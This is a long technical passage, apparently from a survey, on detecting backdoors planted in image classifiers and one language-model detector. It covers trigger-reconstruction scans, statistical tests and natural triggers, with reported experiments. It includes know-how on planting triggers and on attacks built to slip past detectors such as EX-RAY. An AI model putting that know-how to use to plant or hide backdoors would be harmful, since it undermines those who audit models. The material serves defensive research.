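With 90 class pairs, the smallest trigger may be quite small by chance. Xiang and colleagues therefore calculate how often a clean model's smallest trigger would be at least as small as the one observed. This is an order-statistic test, meaning a test on the largest or smallest value in a sample.

The first step is to replace each recovered trigger's size with its reciprocal, $r=1/\text{size}$. Small triggers then have large values, in the long right-hand tail of the distribution. A failed search, which stops at its size cap, gives a reciprocal near zero and so has little effect on the tail.

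The next step is to estimate the null distribution, which is the distribution of $r$ for clean pairs. Xiang and colleagues fit a Gamma distribution, a flexible family of right-skewed curves for positive values. They assume that the model has at most one target class, so a backdoor can affect at most $K-1$ of the $K(K-1)$ pairs. They therefore leave the $K-1$ largest reciprocals out of the fit. With ten classes, they fit the curve to 81 of the 90 values.

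Leaving them out creates a new difficulty. If the model is clean, the nine omitted values are simply the upper end of the ordinary distribution. A curve fitted to the other 81 as though they were a complete sample would have too short a tail, and the nine would then look anomalous. The fit must allow for the cut. Let $g$ be the Gamma density, $G(r)$ the probability of a value up to $r$, and $r_{\min}$ the smallest omitted value. Xiang and colleagues choose the parameters that maximise

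$$\prod_i \frac{g(r_i)}{G(r_{\min})}$$

over the values they kept. Dividing by $G(r_{\min})$ makes this a conditional fit: it describes how values below the cut are distributed and leaves open how many ordinary values lie above it. The same parameters then define the complete curve, including its tail.

If the pairs are independent, the probability that all of them stay at or below the largest observed value $r_{\max}$ is $G(r_{\max})$ multiplied by itself once per pair. The p-value, the probability that a clean model produces a maximum at least this large, is therefore

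$$p = 1-G(r_{\max})^{K(K-1)}$$

With 90 pairs, $G(r_{\max})=0.999$ gives $p=0.086$. Only one ordinary pair in a thousand would have such a small trigger, but $p$ is still above the usual detection threshold of 0.05. A value of 0.9999 gives $p=0.009$, which is below the threshold. With the 1,806 pairs of a 43-class model, $G(r_{\max})$ would have to exceed 0.99997 for a detection at the same threshold.

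The table shows how the basic version of the test performs on the 25 CIFAR-10 models of each kind under different thresholds and fits. It uses the stricter count, which requires the right source and target class.

| Threshold and fit | Four pixels, one source class | Chessboard, one source class | Chessboard, nine source classes | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, conditional fit | 84% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
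| 0.05, conditional fit | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2, conditional fit | 96% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05, fit to all 90 values | 48% | 44% | 52% | 100% |

The last row shows why the backdoored pairs are left out of the fit. Including them stretches the tail of the null distribution, so the test misses them. With the conditional fit, the threshold hardly affects the result. *Neural Cleanse* cannot reliably separate the chessboard backdoors with one source class from clean models at any threshold, because their anomaly indices overlap.

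In theory the threshold equals the false-alarm rate, so a threshold of 0.2 should have flagged about five of the 25 clean models, but it flagged none. Xiang and colleagues explain that the reciprocals of these models had fewer values in the tail than a Gamma distribution predicts. The test was therefore conservative here, but its p-value was not an exact probability. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because pairs with the same target class share the features that make that class easy or hard to reach.

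Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, choose the omitted values by class instead of by size. For each possible target class $c$, they leave out the $K-1$ pairs with that target, fit the Gamma curve to the rest and compute $p_c=1-G_c(r_c)^{K-1}$, where $r_c$ is the largest omitted value. They then take the smallest of the $K$ results and correct for having had $K$ chances:

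$$p=1-(1-p_{\min})^K$$

Substituting the formula for $p_c$ gives $1-G_c(r_c)^{K(K-1)}$, the same expression as before. The two versions differ only in which values they leave out. Leaving values out by class does not cut off the upper end of the sample, so it needs no conditional fit.

This version detected all 36 attacks in the experiment and identified the correct target class each time, with one false alarm on 12 clean training sets. The attacks combined six faint patterns with one, three or nine source classes, on a wide and a narrow network. However, the defender had the poisoned training set and used it in the search, so the results do not show how this version would perform on a finished model without the training data.

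### Correcting for classes the model already confuses

A class pair can have a small trigger just because the model often mistakes one class for the other. If a classifier already labels 10% of cars as trucks, a search that stops when 80% are labeled as trucks has to raise the rate by only 70 percentage points. The resulting trigger is too small to compare fairly with those for other class pairs.

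Xiang and colleagues estimate the missing part of the change's size from data recorded during the search. After every step, they record the size of the change and the share of images that the model assigns to the target class. They then find the extra size $d_0$ that, when added to every recorded size, makes the data best fit a smooth curve starting from zero size and zero misclassification. The corrected size is the final size plus $d_0$.

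Suppose the share rises in a straight line from 10% at size 0 to 80% at size 0.7. Extended backwards, the line reaches 0% at size −0.1, so the correction is 0.1 and the corrected size is 0.8. Xiang and colleagues used a third-order polynomial instead of a line, and orders 2, 4 and 5 gave similar results. Pairs without initial confusion need no correction.

The correction raised detection of the four-pixel backdoors from 92% to 96% at a threshold of 0.05, a difference of one model, and from 84% to 96% at a threshold of 0.01. It is mainly meant to prevent false alarms, but the experiment could not test this because the uncorrected version produced none. The correction also does not help when two classes look alike but the model seldom confuses them. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the trigger for such a pair may be as small as a planted one.

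### Comparing activations instead of sizes

Wang, Zhang and colleagues test whether the shared change and the per-image changes from their two searches have similar effects inside the network, without considering the size of the trigger. The effects should be similar if class $t$ is the target of a backdoor. In a clean model, the per-image changes can exploit features peculiar to each image.

The comparison uses the outputs of the layer just before the final classification. Let $a_i$ be the list of outputs for image $i$ with the shared change, and $b_i$ the list with the image's own change. Their cosine similarity is

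$$v_i=\frac{a_i\cdot b_i}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_i\|}$$

The similarity $v_i$ equals 1 when the same neurons respond in the same proportions, even if one response is stronger overall. The score of class $t$ is the median of $v_i$ over the images, and a score of at least 0.7 marks the class as a backdoor target. In the distributions that Wang, Zhang and colleagues plotted, the similarities clustered near 1 for the true target class and were spread around 0 for other classes.

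The rule was tested on 85 backdoored and 85 clean models, using three network types and images from CIFAR-10, a German traffic sign dataset and a nine-class version of ImageNet. The triggers were dots, crosses, triangles and watermarks, and some models had two target classes. The defender had two clean images per class for traffic signs and five per class for the other datasets.

| Measure and decision rule | Backdoored models found | Clean models passed |
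|---|---|---|
| Similarity, fixed threshold of 0.7 | 82 of 85 | 84 of 85 |
| Similarity, MAD outlier test | 74 of 85 | 67 of 85 |
| *Neural Cleanse*, MAD outlier test | 48 of 85 | 54 of 85 |

The middle row shows how much of the improvement comes from the similarity measure and how much from the fixed threshold. With the same kind of outlier test as *Neural Cleanse*, the similarity measure finds 26 more backdoored models, so most of the gain in detection comes from the measure. For clean models, the measure accounts for only 13 of the 30 additional passes, and the fixed threshold accounts for the other 17.

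In this comparison, *Neural Cleanse* classified 60% of the 170 models correctly, far below the 95% or more in Dong and colleagues' tests. The gap between *Neural Cleanse* and the similarity test therefore depends heavily on the models and settings, though the similarity test's results remain strong.

The similarity test can also find backdoors that work only some of the time. When the attacker poisoned fewer training images, the test's AUC was 0.95 for a trigger success rate of 82%, 0.91 for 65%, and 0.82 for 30%. However, the shared change must move images of every class except the target, so the test, like a target-wise scan, is weak against triggers that work on only one source class.

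Choosing a threshold such as 0.7 is difficult. With any threshold from 0.54 to 0.896, the test detected more than 76.5% of backdoored models and passed more than 82% of clean ones, but the best results require a value well inside that range. In their 2022 experiments on two-class models, Xiang and colleagues found that the suitable similarity threshold varied with both the dataset and the network architecture. A defender without known clean and backdoored models of the same kind has no reliable way to set the threshold.

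### Models with few classes

The anomaly index cannot work with two classes. The median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so both are equally far from it, and that distance is also the MAD. Each class therefore gets an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the sizes are. With three classes, the result depends on how close the two larger sizes are. Masks of 60, 78 and 80 give the smallest an index of 6.1, although it is only 23% smaller than the next.

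The order-statistic test has more values, but still too few when the classifier has few classes. With three classes, four of the six pairs remain for fitting a curve with two parameters. With two classes, only one pair remains, which is not enough to fit the curve. The similarity test can judge each class separately, but it needs a threshold from another source.

Xiang and colleagues (2022) introduced expected transferability (ET), a measure with a threshold that does not depend on the dataset. The defender finds the smallest change that makes the model misclassify one clean image, then applies that change to the other images of the same class. Since one search may miss a change that transfers, the defender repeats the search from random starts until four runs in a row add no newly misclassified image. ET is the average share of other images that change class.

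The threshold is one half, and a short argument explains it. Take two random images of the same class. Let $P_M$ be the probability that each image's change also works on the other, and $P_N$ the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases the transfer works in only one direction, and by symmetry each direction is equally likely. Therefore

$$\mathrm{ET}=P_M+\tfrac12(1-P_M-P_N)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(P_M-P_N)$$

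ET exceeds one half exactly when mutual transfer ($P_M$) is more common than no transfer ($P_N$). In a clean model, the smallest change for one image usually fails on another, so $P_N$ should be larger. If the model has a backdoor, searches from different images can all arrive at the trigger, so $P_M$ should be larger. The claim about clean models is empirical. Xiang and colleagues supported it by showing that, for most pairs of images, a change that works on both has to be larger than the smallest change that works on either one alone.

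ET was tested on two-class models made from six datasets, with 20 clean images per class. The additive-trigger version found all the target classes in 136 of 145 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 145 clean ones. The patch version succeeded on 103 of 105 backdoored models but flagged 14 of the 145 clean ones. A defender who does not know the type of trigger has to run both versions and accept false alarms from either.

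ET also avoids the problem of many infected classes, because it tests each class without comparing it with the others. On the full CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 datasets, the highest ET in each model was between 0.65 and 0.99 for models with one, two or three backdoors, and at most 0.27 for clean models. This test covered only one model for each dataset and number of backdoors. It also pooled all the possible source classes, so a trigger that works on only one of them would transfer to few of the images.

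### Retests and new measures since 2025

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, retested the size-based methods on backdoors planted with as few poisoned images as possible. They argue that comparisons between classes fail when a clean class has such distinctive features that a small change can imitate them, or when the backdoor is weak compared with the target class's ordinary features.

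Their remedy changes the trigger search but keeps the comparison. For each class, they use clean images to learn which internal features the model needs to recognise it. The search then penalises triggers that make stamped images produce those features. This removes the easiest way to get images classified as a clean class, so the trigger for that class should have to grow. For the true target class, the search can still use the backdoor, so the trigger can stay small.

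The share of clean models that passed was much lower than in the original papers:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs | TinyImageNet, 40 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | 72% | 62% | 10% |
| *Neural Cleanse* with the new penalty | 70% | 74% | 28% |
| Xiang and colleagues' pair-wise method | 62% | 42% | 100% |
| Pair-wise method with the new penalty | 72% | 66% | 100% |

The percentages are rough because each comes from only ten models, scanned five times each from different random starts, but they still give strong reason to doubt nominal thresholds. A threshold of 0.05 should pass about 95% of clean models, and the pair-wise method had passed all 25 clean CIFAR-10 models in its original test.

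The penalty improved detection more consistently than it reduced false alarms. For a BadNets trigger in 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, with every class except the target as a source, detection rose from 90% to 100% for *Neural Cleanse* and from 0% to 54% for the pair-wise method. The best detector overall in these tests, which passed 96% of clean CIFAR-10 models, searches for an entire image that the model assigns to a class by the widest possible margin, rather than reconstructing a trigger.

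Yang and colleagues also tested the attack that uses correctly labelled trigger images to limit collateral damage. With this attack, the detection rate of a one-pixel trigger with a single source class fell from 100% to 84% for the pair-wise method, and from 78% to 10% for *Neural Cleanse*.

Some new detectors fix the trigger's size in advance, so they need a measure other than size. *CLIP-Inspector* flags a class when one pass of the search produces both an unusually low average loss and a high success rate. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, the triggers it recovered for the target class succeeded on 95% of images under one attack and 99% under another. No other class in those models exceeded 28%. One class in a clean model reached 34%, so a moderate success rate alone is weak evidence of a backdoor.

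*CSO-LLM* (2026), a detector for language models, still applies an order-statistic test to the average margins of its recovered triggers if the model has at least a set minimum number of classes. Otherwise, it uses a fixed threshold.

*Lie Detector* (2025) adds a check that requires no comparison between classes. The defender trains the model a little further on a tenth of the clean images and measures the trigger's success rate before and after. A large drop counts as evidence of a planted backdoor, because training on clean images is expected to weaken one. But a small drop does not rule out a backdoor. When Wang, Yao and colleagues briefly retrained their own four backdoored models on clean images, the planted triggers still worked more than 93% of the time.

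## Telling a planted trigger from a natural weakness

An anomalously small trigger shows that one class is unusually easy to reach, but not that an attacker made it so. Tao and colleagues ran their pixel-saving search on a normally trained ImageNet classifier and found a pattern that makes it label 70% of unseen loggerhead sea turtle photographs as kangaroos. The pattern changes 822 pixels, less than 2% of the picture. The *Neural Cleanse* search needed about 27,000 pixels for the same pair of classes, so a better search also finds more small triggers in clean models.

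Such a pattern is a natural trigger, which works like a planted one although nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model.

### How common and how strong natural triggers are

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* surveys 56 models downloaded from the internet: 20 ImageNet classifiers, 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, 14 language models and two models that analyse program code. The researchers looked for natural triggers that took the same forms as those in 20 published backdoor attacks and were no larger. They found 315, with at least one in every model. *Neural Cleanse* found 24 in the same models, the neuron-based scanner ABS found 53, and Tao and colleagues' method found 65, all of them patches.

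The table gives success rates for some of the forms on the CIFAR-10 models. Each trigger had to work on images of all classes, and the figure for each model is the highest rate across five or six target classes.

| Form of trigger | Average success | Range over 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 88% | 76–96% |
| Patch that varies with the image | 84% | 59–98% |
| Half of a picture from another class | 99.95% | 99.9–100% |
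| Faint pattern blended over the image | 86% | 61–99.9% |
| Imitation of a reflection in glass | 80% | 60–92% |
| Photo filter | 68% | 30–94% |
| Slight warping of the image | 32% | 19–46% |

The third row is weak evidence of hidden weaknesses. The survey's definition requires that a person still see the original class, but the researchers checked only that the change stayed within a size limit, and most people would recognise an aeroplane from half a picture of one. The patches are stronger evidence. On an ImageNet classifier, a natural patch of roughly 22 by 22 pixels sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to its target class. The planted patch that set the size limit measured about 48 by 48.

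Reese and colleagues compared natural and planted triggers in the traffic-sign models from the eleventh round of the TrojAI competition. They optimised patches of three sizes, on the sign and in the background, for both clean and backdoored models. Large patches often worked on both kinds of model. Small patches on the sign, which resembled the planted triggers in form, exceeded 80% success in some backdoored models. When such a patch was applied to images from one of the planted trigger's source classes, it led to the attacker's target class in 73% of cases, so the search had mostly rediscovered the backdoor.

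After the researchers excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, success rates looked similar in clean and backdoored models. No small patch on the sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Black squares, random noise and unfamiliar signs did worse than optimised patches, so covering part of the sign does not explain the effect.

Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. That is a fair reading of these models, but 80% is not a general dividing line. The 93.82% patch is well above it, and one of the planted triggers in Sun and Kolter's tests worked on only 54% of images. The competition's organisers engineered their triggers to be reliable, and a trigger planted by an attacker who accepts a lower success rate would lack the reliability that distinguishes theirs.

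Natural triggers can cause a scanner to flag many clean models. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) ran the ABS scanner on the 552 clean training models of the second TrojAI round. It wrongly flagged 218 of them with a trigger size limit of 900 pixels, and more than 400 with a limit of 3,200. Lowering the limit could make the scanner miss real backdoors, because the planted polygons in that round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels.

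Reese and colleagues report a much lower figure for the same round, with at least half of the teams misjudging only 2 of the 72 clean test models. In nine of the first twelve rounds, the share of clean models misjudged this way was between 4% and 14%. These figures are for the teams' best entries, which could use evidence beyond the raw output of one trigger search to discard a natural trigger.

The clean models that most teams misjudged tended to have stronger adversarial training, which means training on deliberately perturbed images, even though the organisers had introduced it in the third round partly to suppress natural triggers. Reese and colleagues did not establish that the misjudged models contain natural triggers, so adversarial training may confuse detectors for some other reason. In the survey, patches still succeeded more than 70% of the time on ImageNet models with mild adversarial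 training. The strongest training pushed the patch over the size limit, but that model classified only 56% of clean images correctly, compared with 76% for a normal one.

### Where natural triggers come from

Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it belongs to the object. Tao and colleagues give the example of a face dataset in which one person always wears the same unusual glasses. A model trained on it may identify anyone in those glasses as that person. Reese and colleagues describe a classifier of aerial photographs that learns to associate football pitches with schools. A pitch on a military base could then make the model report a school, and an adversary who knew this could build a pitch there.

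Other natural triggers arise because two classes are similar. Liu and colleagues found a 25 by 25 pixel patch that made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another small bird. The patch resembles a junco's eyes and beak. In one clean TrojAI model, two of the sign classes were blue octagons that differed only in the small symbol at the centre, and the recovered trigger resembled the target's symbol. A model must use that symbol to separate the two classes, so a small trigger for the pair almost inevitably exists.

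Every pair of source and target classes has a natural trigger if the trigger can be any size. As Liu and colleagues point out, pasting a picture of the target class over 80% of an image will usually change the classifier's answer. Defenders have difficulty because some pairs have natural triggers as small as a planted patch.

The survey provides evidence that the training data matter more than the particular network. Its researchers built triggers that worked on three models at once, then tested them on models with other architectures trained on the same dataset. Most of the triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time. The weakest, which changed the style of the whole image, still worked on around half the images on three of the models, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Because the test used only one dataset, repeating it with models trained on different photographs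 of the same classes would show more directly how much the dataset contributes.

### Comparing the trigger with the difference between the classes

The junco patch works because it contains features that distinguish a junco from a hummingbird, whereas a yellow square planted to turn stop signs into speed-limit signs contains nothing that distinguishes those signs. Liu and colleagues built EX-RAY on this difference. It takes a trigger from any scanner and checks whether the trigger acts through the neurons that separate the two classes.

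Let $g(x)$ be the outputs of a late convolutional layer for image $x$, and $h$ the rest of the network, so that the model computes $h(g(x))$. EX-RAY looks for a mask $M$ over the feature maps of that layer, each of which holds the responses of one filter across the image. This mask selects neurons, not pixels. For an image $x_s$ of the source class and $x_t$ of the target class, it must satisfy

$$h\big(M\,g(x_s)+(1-M)\,g(x_t)\big)=s \qquad\qquad h\big((1-M)\,g(x_s)+M\,g(x_t)\big)=t$$

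Swapping the selected values between the two images swaps the model's answers. As in a pixel mask, mask entries between 0 and 1 mix the values from the two images.

The search starts with every value in $M$ at 1, because swapping the whole layer is certain to swap the answers. It then minimises the sum of $M$. Whenever the classification loss for either condition rises above a threshold, the search gives that loss a much larger weight until the condition holds again. When there are many images, EX-RAY pairs them at random, using each once, to avoid checking every possible pair.

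The full procedure has four steps:

1. Find the mask $M_1$ that swaps clean source images with clean target images.
2. Find the mask $M_2$ that swaps clean source images with the same images carrying the recovered trigger.
3. Call the trigger natural if the two masks largely coincide, that is, if
$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i},M_{2,i}) > \beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\ \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$
where $\beta$ is a fraction that the defender chooses.
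4. If the masks differ, exchange their roles. Use $M_2$ to swap the two classes and $M_1$ to swap the clean and triggered images. If more than 80% of the images get the intended answer in all four directions, call the trigger natural after all.

Suppose $M_1$ is (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2) and $M_2$ is (0.9, 1, 0, 0.1, 0). Each sums to 2, and their overlap is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, or 85%. If $M_2$ were (0, 0.2, 1, 0.8, 0), the overlap would be only 10%, which points to a planted trigger. Step 4 is needed because the search is random and has local optima, so two different masks can have the same effect. The model counts as clean only if every trigger the scanner recovered is natural.

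*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), the later version of the work, illustrates the smallest set of differing features with two faces that differ only in the nose. Swapping the noses swaps the identities. Swapping both the noses and the mouths does too, but the mouths don't count as a difference because swapping them is unnecessary.

The exchange has to work in both directions because a trigger in a clean model may hide features of the source class instead of adding features of the target. Copying values only from target images into source images would miss such triggers. On the second-round models with polygon triggers, the two one-way versions were 82% and 83% accurate, and the full method was 88% accurate.

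The next table shows Liu and colleagues' results from adding EX-RAY to four scanners on second-round models. The first three rows cover 276 backdoored and 552 clean models, and the last row covers 146 backdoored and 158 clean models. The full detector from SRI, a research institute that took part in the competition, adds a trained classifier to its trigger search.

| Scanner | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
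|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 254 → 198 | 218 → 19 | 71% → 88% |
| *Neural Cleanse* | 180 → 127 | 332 → 73 | 48% → 73% |
| SRI trigger search | 164 → 112 | 272 → 97 | 54% → 69% |
| SRI full detector | 120 → 119 | 17 → 9 | 86% → 88% |

The accuracy column makes the method look better than it is, because two thirds of the models in the first three rows are clean and a detector that passed everything would score 67%. The average of the detection rate and the share of clean models passed still rises, from 76% to 84% for ABS and from 53% to 66% for *Neural Cleanse*. However, the filter wrongly clears between a fifth and a third of the backdoored models that the first three scanners had caught, and it cannot recover a backdoor that the scanner missed. After tuning on the competition's public models, ABS combined with EX-RAY reached an AUC of about 0.9 on the hidden test models in rounds two to four,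 compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for ABS alone.

Liu and colleagues also describe cases where EX-RAY fails. In one clean model, the two classes were so similar that almost any small disturbance changed the prediction. The recovered trigger resembled neither class's distinguishing features, so EX-RAY misclassified it as planted. In a backdoored model, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the source and target signs differed mainly in having red or white borders, so EX-RAY misclassified the model as clean.

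An attacker can aim for the second outcome by training the model so that triggered images produce the same internal activity as clean images of the target class. Against a strong version of this attack, EX-RAY still flagged the backdoored model, but it also flagged 13 of 20 clean models. The attack lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 82%, which might deter a user who knew what accuracy to expect.

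### Other evidence about origin

Testing a reconstructed trigger on held-out images shows whether it overfits the images used to reconstruct it. Overfitting was severe in the fourth TrojAI round, where ABS had two to five clean images per model and flagged 355 of 504 clean models as backdoored. A trigger that passes the test may still come from a natural weakness, as the turtle and 22 by 22 pixel patches did.

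A trigger's robustness to small transformations is a poor guide to whether it was planted. Tao and colleagues used *Neural Cleanse* to recover triggers from a clean ImageNet model, and most stopped working after a rotation of two degrees or a rescaling to 96%. The triggers their own search found in the same model were consistently more robust, so fragility depends a good deal on the search method. Planted triggers can also be fragile, as Xiang and colleagues found for those with a fixed position.

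Heavier disturbance may better distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. Sun and Kolter's nine-pixel backdoor survived noise that destroyed almost all normal recognition, as expected of a shortcut that does not depend on the object. The survey tested natural patches against STRIP, a defence that overlays an input with other pictures and flags it if the prediction stays unusually stable. On 17 of 20 ImageNet models, STRIP let through at least a fifth of the images carrying a natural patch. The researchers attribute this to natural triggers being made of ordinary features, which blend with those of the added pictures. If so, a recovered trigger whose effect persists under such mixing is more likely to be planted, but nobody has turned this into a calibrated test of whether a trigger was planted.

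A defender can also try the trigger on clean models trained for the same task. A natural trigger often works on them too, because they learned similar features from similar data. A planted trigger should fail on a model that never saw the poisoned images. But a failure is weaker evidence that the trigger was planted than a success is that it is natural. The survey's triggers were optimised on three models together, and one recovered from a single suspect model would probably transfer less well even if it were natural. The comparison can also mislead if the supposedly clean models were trained on the same poisoned dataset.

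Retraining a model to ignore the triggers recovered from it can also help tell planted triggers from natural ones. Liu and colleagues did this with five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models. In the backdoored models, the average size of the smallest remaining trigger rose from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by 1 percentage point. In the clean models, the average size rose only from 26 to 60, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. We would expect this difference if a planted shortcut is an addition the model can lose, while a natural trigger relies on features the model uses for its proper task. However, ten models are too few to set a threshold.

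### Whether the origin matters

Liu and colleagues treat natural triggers as false alarms. They compare a backdoor scanner to a virus scanner, which nobody would use if it kept flagging harmless files, and argue that a model's makers should not be blamed because two birds look alike. They think a user can keep a model with natural triggers and take precautions, whereas a model with a planted backdoor is malicious and should not be used. The survey instead considers natural and planted triggers equally dangerous, because an attacker can exploit both. Anyone with a copy of a clean model and a few pictures can search for a natural trigger without tampering with the training data.

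For a defender looking for sabotage, the first view is clearly right, and it matters more when attacks are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a planted backdoor. At the second-round error rates above, ABS alone would raise about 430 alarms for each correct one. Adding EX-RAY would reduce that to about 50, which is still far too many to justify accusing a supplier based on an alarm alone.

For someone deciding whether to put a model in a car, the survey has the better argument. A stop sign misread because of a natural patch is as dangerous as one misread because of a planted patch. But "equally" is too strong. An attacker who plants a trigger can choose an everyday object, such as a yellow Post-it note, and check that it works before the model is released, while one who relies on a natural trigger has to use whatever pattern the search returns. However, anyone can search a public model for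 natural triggers, whereas only one party knows a planted trigger at first.

The trigger's origin affects what to do next. Replacing a backdoored model with one from a trustworthy source removes the problem. If the trigger is natural, replacing the model may not help, because a new model trained on the same data is likely to have a similar weakness. More varied training data would address the cause.

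### Why a trigger cannot prove intent

The photographs of the person with the unusual glasses may all show the glasses because the person always wears them, or because an attacker who wanted glasses to act as a trigger selected those photographs. The two cases could produce identical datasets and identical models. If they did, neither examining the weights nor recovering a trigger from them could distinguish the accident from the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that a defender therefore has to assume something about the attack.

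EX-RAY assumes that planted triggers use features foreign to the target class. If a trigger uses such features, works almost every time and fails on independently trained models, a planted backdoor becomes the more likely explanation. Even then, the evidence concerns how the model came to respond to the pattern, not whether anyone intended it to. A watermark that one supplier's camera printed on every picture of a single class could produce the same result by accident.

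Evidence of intent has to come from outside the model. If the supplier hands over the training set, the defender can search it for mislabeled pictures that contain the recovered pattern, which a BadNets attack leaves behind. The defender can also retrain from the declared data and code to see whether those data are enough to produce the trigger. If they are not, somebody changed the data, the procedure or the finished weights, and the defender can next examine the records of who had access to them.

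## What a recovered trigger reveals about the backdoor

A recovered trigger gives evidence about what the backdoor does and how it was built, although the weights cannot show whether anyone intended it. The evidence is strongest for the target class, weaker for the source classes and the trigger's location and size, and weakest for the trigger's colours and shape and the neurons involved.

### Target and source classes

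Each search fixes a target class and keeps only image changes that make the classifier predict that class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the rest, the classifier has a shortcut to that class, whatever the recovered pattern looks like. The main doubt is whether the shortcut is a backdoor or only a natural weakness.

The source classes are less certain because of collateral damage, the spread of a backdoor to classes the attacker did not choose. Xiang and colleagues measured it on their 50 CIFAR-10 models with a single source class, in which the trigger was meant to cause only cars to be classified as trucks. They added each model's trigger to 1,000 test images from each of the eight remaining classes. Many of the models classified a large share of these images as trucks too.

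Whenever Xiang and colleagues' scan identified a source class the attacker had not chosen, the planted trigger still worked on more than 88.4% of that class's images. The scan was wrong about the attacker's choice, but it had correctly found images that the backdoor affects. Because a backdoor can also affect classes the attacker didn't choose, it is hard to tell whether it was planted for one source class or several, so they report only the most extreme pair of source and target classes.

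To find out which classes are at risk, a defender can apply the recovered trigger to clean images from every class and measure how often the predicted label changes. A high rate shows that a class is vulnerable, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it is safe, because the search fitted the trigger to images of one source class and the attacker's pattern may work on more classes.

### Location, size and colour

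Wang and colleagues compared the planted and recovered triggers in their six models. They had backdoored four by poisoning the training data with a white square in the bottom right corner of the images. The other two came from Trojan Attack, which does not need the original training data. The attacker designs a trigger that activates chosen neurons as strongly as possible, then retrains the model so that those neurons lead to the target class.

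| Model | Planted mask size | Recovered mask size | Recovered as share of planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.0 | 75% |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 16 | 14.7 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.8 | 91% |
| Faces of 65 people (PubFig) | 576 | 171 | 30% |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311 | 9% |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574 | 16% |

The recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the planted one in the four poisoned models, but in the two Trojan Attack models it appeared elsewhere in the image and looked different. Even for poisoned models, the location is only approximate. In Guo and colleagues' test, little more than half of the *Neural Cleanse* mask lay inside the planted square. If an attacker varies the trigger's position during training, there is no single location to find.

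The recovered mask was smaller than the planted one in all six models, but by very different amounts, so a defender cannot calculate the planted mask's size from the recovered one's. The two sizes do rise together, as Wang and colleagues found when they enlarged the planted square in the traffic-sign model from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16 pixels.

The colour of a recovered trigger is less reliable. The planted squares were white, but the triggers recovered from models that use colour images contained many pixels of other colours. The additive search of Xiang and colleagues had mixed results with fine detail. In their examples, it recovered a recognisable chessboard, but for a four-pixel trigger it mainly changed the area around one of the pixels.

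Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection*, recovered most of six faint patterns closely enough to recognise them. For one pattern that covered the whole image, they report a squared error of 0.00002 per pixel, with pixel values between 0 and 1. This is about one brightness level out of 255, but the pattern itself changed no pixel by more than two levels. A reconstruction can therefore have the right layout but quite inaccurate pixel values.

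Despite these differences, all six triggers recovered by *Neural Cleanse* worked on more than 97.5% of images, compared with more than 97.0% for the planted triggers.

### The neurons that respond

Two triggers can look different and still activate the same backdoor. To check this, Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in each network's second-to-last layer by how much more active they were on triggered images than on clean ones. The backdoor still worked when the researchers kept only the top 1% and set every other neuron in the layer to zero.

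The next table gives the average activity of these neurons. The last column shows how much the top 1% for the recovered trigger overlaps with the top 1% for the planted one, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.

| Model | Clean images | Recovered trigger | Planted trigger | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 | 0.81 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 270 | 304 | 0.89 |
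| YouTube Face | 137 | 1,004 | 1,172 | 0.58 |
| Faces of 65 people | 5.4 | 19.3 | 25.9 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 2.1 | 8.1 | 17.1 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 1.2 | 6.9 | 14.0 | 0.12 |

In every model, the recovered trigger raised the activity of the backdoor neurons to at least 3.5 times its level on clean images. In the four poisoned models, this activity came fairly close to what the planted trigger produced. In the Trojan Attack models, it reached only about half the planted trigger's level, and the overlap was low. An overlap of 0.10 between two sets of equal size means they share about a fifth of their members, so most of the neurons that responded best to the recovered trigger were not the ones that responded best to the planted one. The figure for YouTube Face deserves little weight because that layer has only 160 neurons, so the top 1% is just one or two neurons.

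In practice, a defender does not have the attacker's trigger to compare with the recovered one. The defender can list the neurons that respond to the recovered trigger but cannot tell whether the attacker's trigger activates the same ones. This makes the neurons the hardest part of the evidence to interpret, even though the neurons for the two triggers matched well in the poisoned models.

### Why the match is inexact

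One of the two reasons Wang and colleagues give for the mismatch is that the model may not learn the exact shape and colour of the trigger, in which case the search cannot recover them. Training rewards the network for telling triggered images from clean ones, and part of the pattern may be enough for that. For one of the six faint patterns that Xiang and colleagues tested, the search recovered only the topmost pixel, and they report that the classifier had learned only that pixel.

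The other reason is the sparsity penalty. If the model responds to the whole square but 12 of its 16 pixels are enough, the search removes the remaining four. The penalty probably also explains part of the large gap for the 576-pixel square, since a bigger patch is likely to have more unnecessary pixels.

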